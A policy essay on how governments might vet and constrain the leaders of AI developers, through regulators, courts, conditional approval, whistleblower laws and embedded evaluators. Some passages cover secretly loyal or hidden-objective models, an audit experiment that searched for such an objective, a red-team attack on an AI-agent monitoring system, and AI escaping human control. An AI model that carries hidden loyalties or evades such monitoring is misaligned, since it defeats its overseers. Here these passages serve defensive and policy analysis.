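In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI counterpart to FINRA. AI companies would fund it, the federal government would oversee it, and independent technical experts would review models. According to Axios, reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. Trump had not yet reviewed that plan at the time.

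Both plans concern models, but FINRA also decides whether people may work as brokers, so a later law could let an AI version vet people too. It could pay well enough to hire people who understand AI companies from the inside, and a president would find it harder to give it orders. Hyperdimensional's essay makes a similar case for government-licensed private auditors, and adds that foreign governments might trust these auditors more than a US agency.

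Impartial industry panelists would be hard to find in AI because it has so few companies. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and its disciplinary panels usually combine a professional hearing officer with two people from the industry. Those two can easily come from firms that have never competed with the accused broker's, but on an AI panel they might come from the two main rivals of the accused executive's company.

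American courts have dealt with professional boards that acted against their members' competitors. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), independent optometrists controlled Alabama's licensing board, which was about to decide whether optometrists employed by a chain of shops could keep their licences. The Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the board was too biased to hear the case, because its members could gain business by excluding their competitors. In 2015 the Court ruled that a North Carolina board run mostly by dentists could face antitrust claims for trying to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth, because the state had not actively supervised it.

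Incumbents could also influence the standard. They might ask regulators to require ten years of senior experience and a full set of references from regulated employers, which the head of Google DeepMind could provide but a 26-year-old founder could not. Axios reports that critics worry testing rules would also favor the largest developers, which already have the lawyers and staff to handle complex certification.

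Hassabis's independent experts would reduce the conflict of interest, although companies would still pay their salaries. Machine learning experts also have no special skill at judging which of two former colleagues is lying.

Even a well-run industry body would need government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably cannot lawfully use that much government power unsupervised. Removing the head of an AI developer would presumably need at least as much supervision. The final decision might then return to the SEC, whose chair the president chooses.

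### An independent tribunal

A third option is to let the regulator investigate and bring the case but have independent judges decide it. The United States could use its federal courts, which already hear SEC requests to bar people from running public companies. Federal judges have life tenure, so a president can't dismiss them over an unwelcome ruling. They also have long experience weighing disputed testimony, and specialist witnesses could explain how a safety test works.

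A regulator that wanted to fine people might have to do so in court. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that when the SEC seeks to fine someone for fraud, that person is entitled to a jury trial, which the agency's own judges can't provide.

A vetting body's independence depends partly on who appoints its members. Iran's constitution requires presidents to be trustworthy and pious, and the Guardian Council decides which candidates qualify. In 2024 the council let six of 80 candidates stand. The supreme leader had chosen half of the council's members and appointed the official who nominated the rest. The council has previously rejected two former presidents, so an honest assessment of character probably doesn't explain all of its past rejections.

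Britain's House of Lords Appointments Commission has the opposite weakness, because it checks the propriety of nominees to the upper house of Parliament but can only advise. In 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson appointed a party donor, Peter Cruddas, against its advice.

When Ukraine set up an anti-corruption court in 2019, it gave outsiders real power over who became a judge. Six foreign experts could question candidates whose integrity they doubted, and a challenged candidate needed the support of at least three of them to continue. About 40 of 113 candidates dropped out or lost at this stage. The experts had no careers to protect in Ukraine's courts. But it is as hard to tell whether they chose well as it is with bar examiners, and American politicians would be unlikely to give foreigners a say over American companies.

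For AI, it might be best for an agency to decide whether to approve new leaders, with a right to a full rehearing in court. To remove someone already in charge, the agency would have to persuade a judge first, except in an emergency. This arrangement has serious drawbacks, because trials are slow and usually public, and judges would need a way to protect model secrets and anonymous witnesses. But courts already manage trade secrets in commercial cases, and a quick provisional ruling would limit the delay.

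### Complaints from rivals

Whoever decides will hear a lot from competitors, because many people who know an AI leader well have left to start or join a rival company, as several of Altman's accusers did. A regulator that ignored rivals would lose some of its best witnesses.

A rival can gain from a complaint even if it fails. If a developer is about to sell shares to the public, news that officials are investigating its founder could lower the price or delay the sale. A rival might time its complaint for this reason, and the founder might not be able to prove her innocence for months.

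The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping complaints confidential until it brings a charge. It could also require everyone who complains to describe specific conduct under oath and disclose what they stand to gain, and penalize only knowingly false complaints. Making it an offence for complainants to publicize their complaints before a charge would also reduce the risk, but it would go too far because it would silence people with true stories to tell.

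A rival's complaint should never be enough by itself to open a formal case. If a competitor claims that a founder hid a safety test, officials can ask the company for the test records within days. If the records show that the board received the results, officials can dismiss the complaint before the founder needs a lawyer or investors hear about it.

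## Conditions, monitoring and shared control as alternatives to exclusion

Even after a fair hearing, a regulator may not know whether an accusation against an AI leader is true. If it can only approve or exclude her, it must either ignore a real risk or punish someone who may be innocent. Approving her with conditions is often better than either.

Suppose a dishonest leader would do 100 units of harm if approved without conditions, and excluding an honest leader would also do 100. Attaching a condition to the approval would itself do 2 units of harm, but would halve the harm done by a dishonest leader. If there is a 30% chance that the leader is dishonest, the expected harm is 30 units for unconditional approval, 70 for exclusion and 17 for conditional approval.

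With these invented figures, the condition is the best choice if the chance of dishonesty is between 4% and about 65%. If her misconduct would be ten times as harmful, the range falls to 0.4% to 16%. Above 16%, exclusion is better, at least if her replacement is harmless. Conditions are therefore better suited to a suspicion that someone misled a board than to substantial evidence of a plan to seize power.

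### From disclosure to suspension

The mildest condition is disclosure of interests: a leader lists the shares, loans and outside jobs that might affect her decisions. A regulator needs no evidence of wrongdoing to ask for this, so it could ask every covered person. A leader could evade disclosure by investing through a relative or a fund, so the form should ask about indirect interests, like the one Sam Altman had in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Officials could leak the list to embarrass her, which is a reason to leave out anything unrelated to AI.

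A regulator can also require a written statement of responsibilities without evidence. A company can make the statement meaningless by naming a junior executive who has no power to stop a release, so the regulator should check that the person responsible for safety tests can delay a launch. After an accident, officials under pressure may blame whoever signed the statement. Britain limits this risk by penalizing managers only if they failed to take reasonable steps.

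Time-limited approval makes sense when a doubt will soon be resolved, for example because a lawsuit is about to go to trial. But a dishonest leader can behave well until the approval becomes permanent. A government can also abuse time limits more easily than the milder conditions, because an executive has a strong reason to please officials as the expiry date approaches. To limit this, the law could make approval permanent on that date unless the regulator brings new evidence.

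The regulator should require a leader to recuse herself from named decisions only if it has evidence of a specific conflict, such as her owning shares in a company that wants to sell computer chips to her firm. She could still tell a colleague beforehand what she wants, and the minutes would show only that she left the room. Officials could also abuse recusal by adding to the list of decisions she must avoid until she runs the company in name only.

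An independent chair or a second signature on important decisions is a heavier burden. Credible, specific evidence that a leader misled the people who were supposed to check her would justify it, even if that evidence falls short of proof. In 2018 the SEC accused Elon Musk of misleading investors with tweets about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the claim. He stayed on as chief executive but gave up the chairmanship for three years, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors and oversee what he published about the company.

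Within five months the SEC asked a judge to hold Musk in contempt for tweeting a production forecast without approval. The two sides then agreed on a more precise list of topics that needed approval. In 2023 a jury found that he was not liable to investors for the original tweets. The settlement had let him keep his job while that question was open, but it also showed how easily a powerful leader can ignore a vague condition. Requiring a second signature constrains a leader even less if the person signing is the leader's friend. A government could also insist on its own ally as chair and use that person to influence the company.

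Officials should suspend a leader during an investigation only if there is a specific allegation of serious misconduct and some reason to think that the leader would destroy evidence, pressure witnesses or do more harm in the meantime. A suspended founder can still phone her staff, who may obey because they expect her back. Suspension without a deadline becomes a ban without a hearing, so regulators would need a timetable like the one for suspended American bankers. Stronger measures, such as a voting trust or a forced sale, take away the leader's control and should require proof.

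### Limits that apply to every leader

Some measures protect the public whether or not anyone suspects the person in charge. Forethought recommends several to prevent AI-enabled coups. Developers would train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant a secret loyalty in a model. Governments would buy military AI from several developers, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup.

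Technical measures would enforce these rules, even against the most senior executives. One team would write the description of how a model should behave, a second would turn it into training data, and a third would train the model. Several people would review all the code. After training, staff would store a digital fingerprint of the weights in several safe places so that they could detect later tampering. Using a version of the model without safeguards might require several people's permission.

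A chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would then need accomplices at several stages, although Forethought notes that two people could conspire to write and approve the necessary code. Forethought suggests that a team of testers try to plant one to find such weaknesses.

Outside auditors would also look for hidden loyalties, which would require deep access to the model. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams that could see the training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

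The remaining recommendations spread power more widely. Developers would have strong, independent boards and share their most dangerous capabilities with auditors and officials, so that no single person had exclusive use of those capabilities. Contracts would let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. AI systems would alert independent people if someone asked for help with a coup.

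Forethought accepts that many of these measures would slow research and that a company's logs could be used against it in court. It is also unsure which rules would work best. Nobody has tested the measures against a real attempt, so the case for them relies mostly on reasoning and general security practice.

### Staff who report misconduct

A leader can quietly remove most of these protections unless someone tells the board or the authorities. In California, developers may not use contracts or policies to stop employees from reporting activities that pose a catastrophic risk or break the state's frontier AI law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority over them at the company, and they need only reasonable cause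 to believe what they report.

The California Legislature also allowed employees who win a retaliation case to recover their legal fees, and required large developers to set up a channel for anonymous internal reports. Developers must regularly share these reports with their officers and directors, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. That exception is valuable if the accused is the chief executive.

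California's whistleblower protections have gaps. The California Labor Code's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, so most lies to a board would not qualify. The law separately bans some false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives staff another ground for reporting. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the protections while amending the bill. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the protections cover only people employed under Californian law.

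New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and covers reports of any breach of the law or any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Staff must usually try to tell their employer before going to the authorities, with exceptions such as when they expect the employer to destroy evidence.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees. An employer that punishes someone who has made a protected report has to prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Act extended this protection, from August 2026, to people who report breaches of the Act.

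Even so, reporting can be risky. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, while they said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The alleged disclosure was to an outside AI safety organization (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

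The public evidence doesn't show who is right. But California's law doesn't name private safety organizations as recipients, so an engineer could lose their job for a well-meant disclosure to one. The researchers also wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If so, OpenAI's staff would tell a regulator less, even if the company had good grounds for dismissing these three.

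### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, so they depend less than a regulator does on someone coming forward. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown weaknesses.

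In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

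METR soon had to publish under these terms. In November it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

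OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access.

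| Evaluator | Team or duration | Notable limit on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic decides what falls into the redaction categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | What staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme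 fell short of Altman's promise.

The evaluators did win some useful rights. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo Research redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work in public. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a chief executive could not keep the findings from the committee's members.

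These evaluators' work could help a regulator judge a leader's honesty, although that is not its purpose. If an evaluator's report shows that a test failed in March, and the chief executive told the board in April that it had passed, the regulator has a specific contradiction to investigate. The limits on using staff conversations matter because an order to hide a result may never be written down.

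Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and narrow redaction rights. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if nobody dealt with them, to a government body. The current programmes are voluntary, so a future chief executive could end them. An Illinois law does require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but only to check that they comply with that law.

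### Do limits on power make vetting unnecessary?

Critics of vetting can argue that a regulator who divides power well enough doesn't need to know who is honest. A rule that nobody can release a model alone stops opportunists with clean records, who would pass vetting. It requires no file on anyone's marriage or debts, and because it applies to every developer, a government would find it harder to use against one executive it dislikes. Vetting would also have fewer people to cover, since almost nobody at a company that truly divided control could act without someone else's agreement.

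Companies usually divide control more thoroughly on paper than in practice. A dishonest chief executive could keep a rule requiring a second signature but appoint a friend to sign. She could also put separate training teams under one manager, replace human code reviewers with AI systems, and cut evaluators' access, citing security. An inspector who looked only at the company's written rules would find them all still in place.

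Auditors cannot yet rule out that a company has deceived them about something important. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out such deception. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A leader who wants to mislead an auditor can therefore choose the most flattering test.

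Forethought responds that even removable limits help. A company's leader cannot rewrite a government contract alone, and other powerful people may resist losing their say in decisions. A leader would also find it hard to justify removing a limit that has a clear purpose and imposes little burden. This argument is persuasive for limits that outsiders enforce, but much less so for limits that depend on the leader's own staff, where vetting could add the most.

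Vetting could also weaken the limits. In the earlier example of 60 AI leaders, a leader who passed the vetting had about a 2.4% chance of being a bad actor, down from 5%. If approval made the board less watchful, and a bad actor became more than twice as likely to succeed as a result, vetting would do more harm than good. Nobody has measured how boards of AI companies would react. A regulator could reduce the danger by stating only that it found no grounds for refusal, and by never accepting an approval as a reason for fewer tests.

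### A chief executive who may have misled her board

Suppose two former directors of an AI developer say its chief executive twice told them a model had passed its safety tests before the tests were finished. Emails confirm the dates. She says she was describing preliminary results and that everyone understood this. After questioning all three, the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that she meant to mislead the board. If it has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, it cannot remove her.

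It could impose four conditions instead.

| Condition | If she misled the board | If she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Directors get the full test results when she does | She can't hide or delay a failure | She loses the chance to explain bad news first |
| The head of safety must also sign each release | She needs an accomplice to release an untested model | Some releases may take longer |
| She reports to the board on safety in writing | A false report leaves proof | She spends a few hours a month on reports |
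| Officials interview safety staff privately twice a year | Staff can reveal pressure to change results | Staff lose some working time |

The second condition works only if the chief executive cannot dismiss the head of safety. Independent directors could hold that power, but if the chief executive has enough votes to replace them, any dismissal should also need the regulator's consent. The interviews would probably reveal more than the database searches used in continuous vetting.

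Given the costs at the start of this section, the expected cost is 40 for outright approval, 60 for exclusion, and 22 for approval with conditions that prevent half the harm. If the conditions prevented only a tenth of the harm, the expected cost would be 38, still slightly lower than for outright approval.

Other conditions would suit this case poorly. Recusing the chief executive from safety decisions would stop her from releasing a dangerous model if she is dishonest, but it would also stop her from delaying one if she is honest. Suspension would achieve little, since the regulator already has the emails and the accusers have left the company. A time limit would give officials influence over her without making any test result harder to hide.

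If a leader gives the board accurate reports for two years, the regulator should be only slightly reassured, because she has little reason to lie when the directors already have the results. Suppose an honest leader has a 95% chance of filing no false reports in that time, and a dishonest one has a 70% chance. A regulator who initially saw a 40% chance that she was dishonest should lower that estimate to about 33% if she files no false reports, and raise it to 80% if she files one. A false report is a realistic possibility even under monitoring, since Florida disciplined some of its conditionally admitted lawyers even though they knew officials were watching.

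A regulator that waited for good behaviour to clear her name could therefore wait many years. It might do better to require every developer to send full test results to its directors and put safety reports in writing. These universal conditions would not stigmatise her, and they would also bind dishonest leaders whom nobody suspected.
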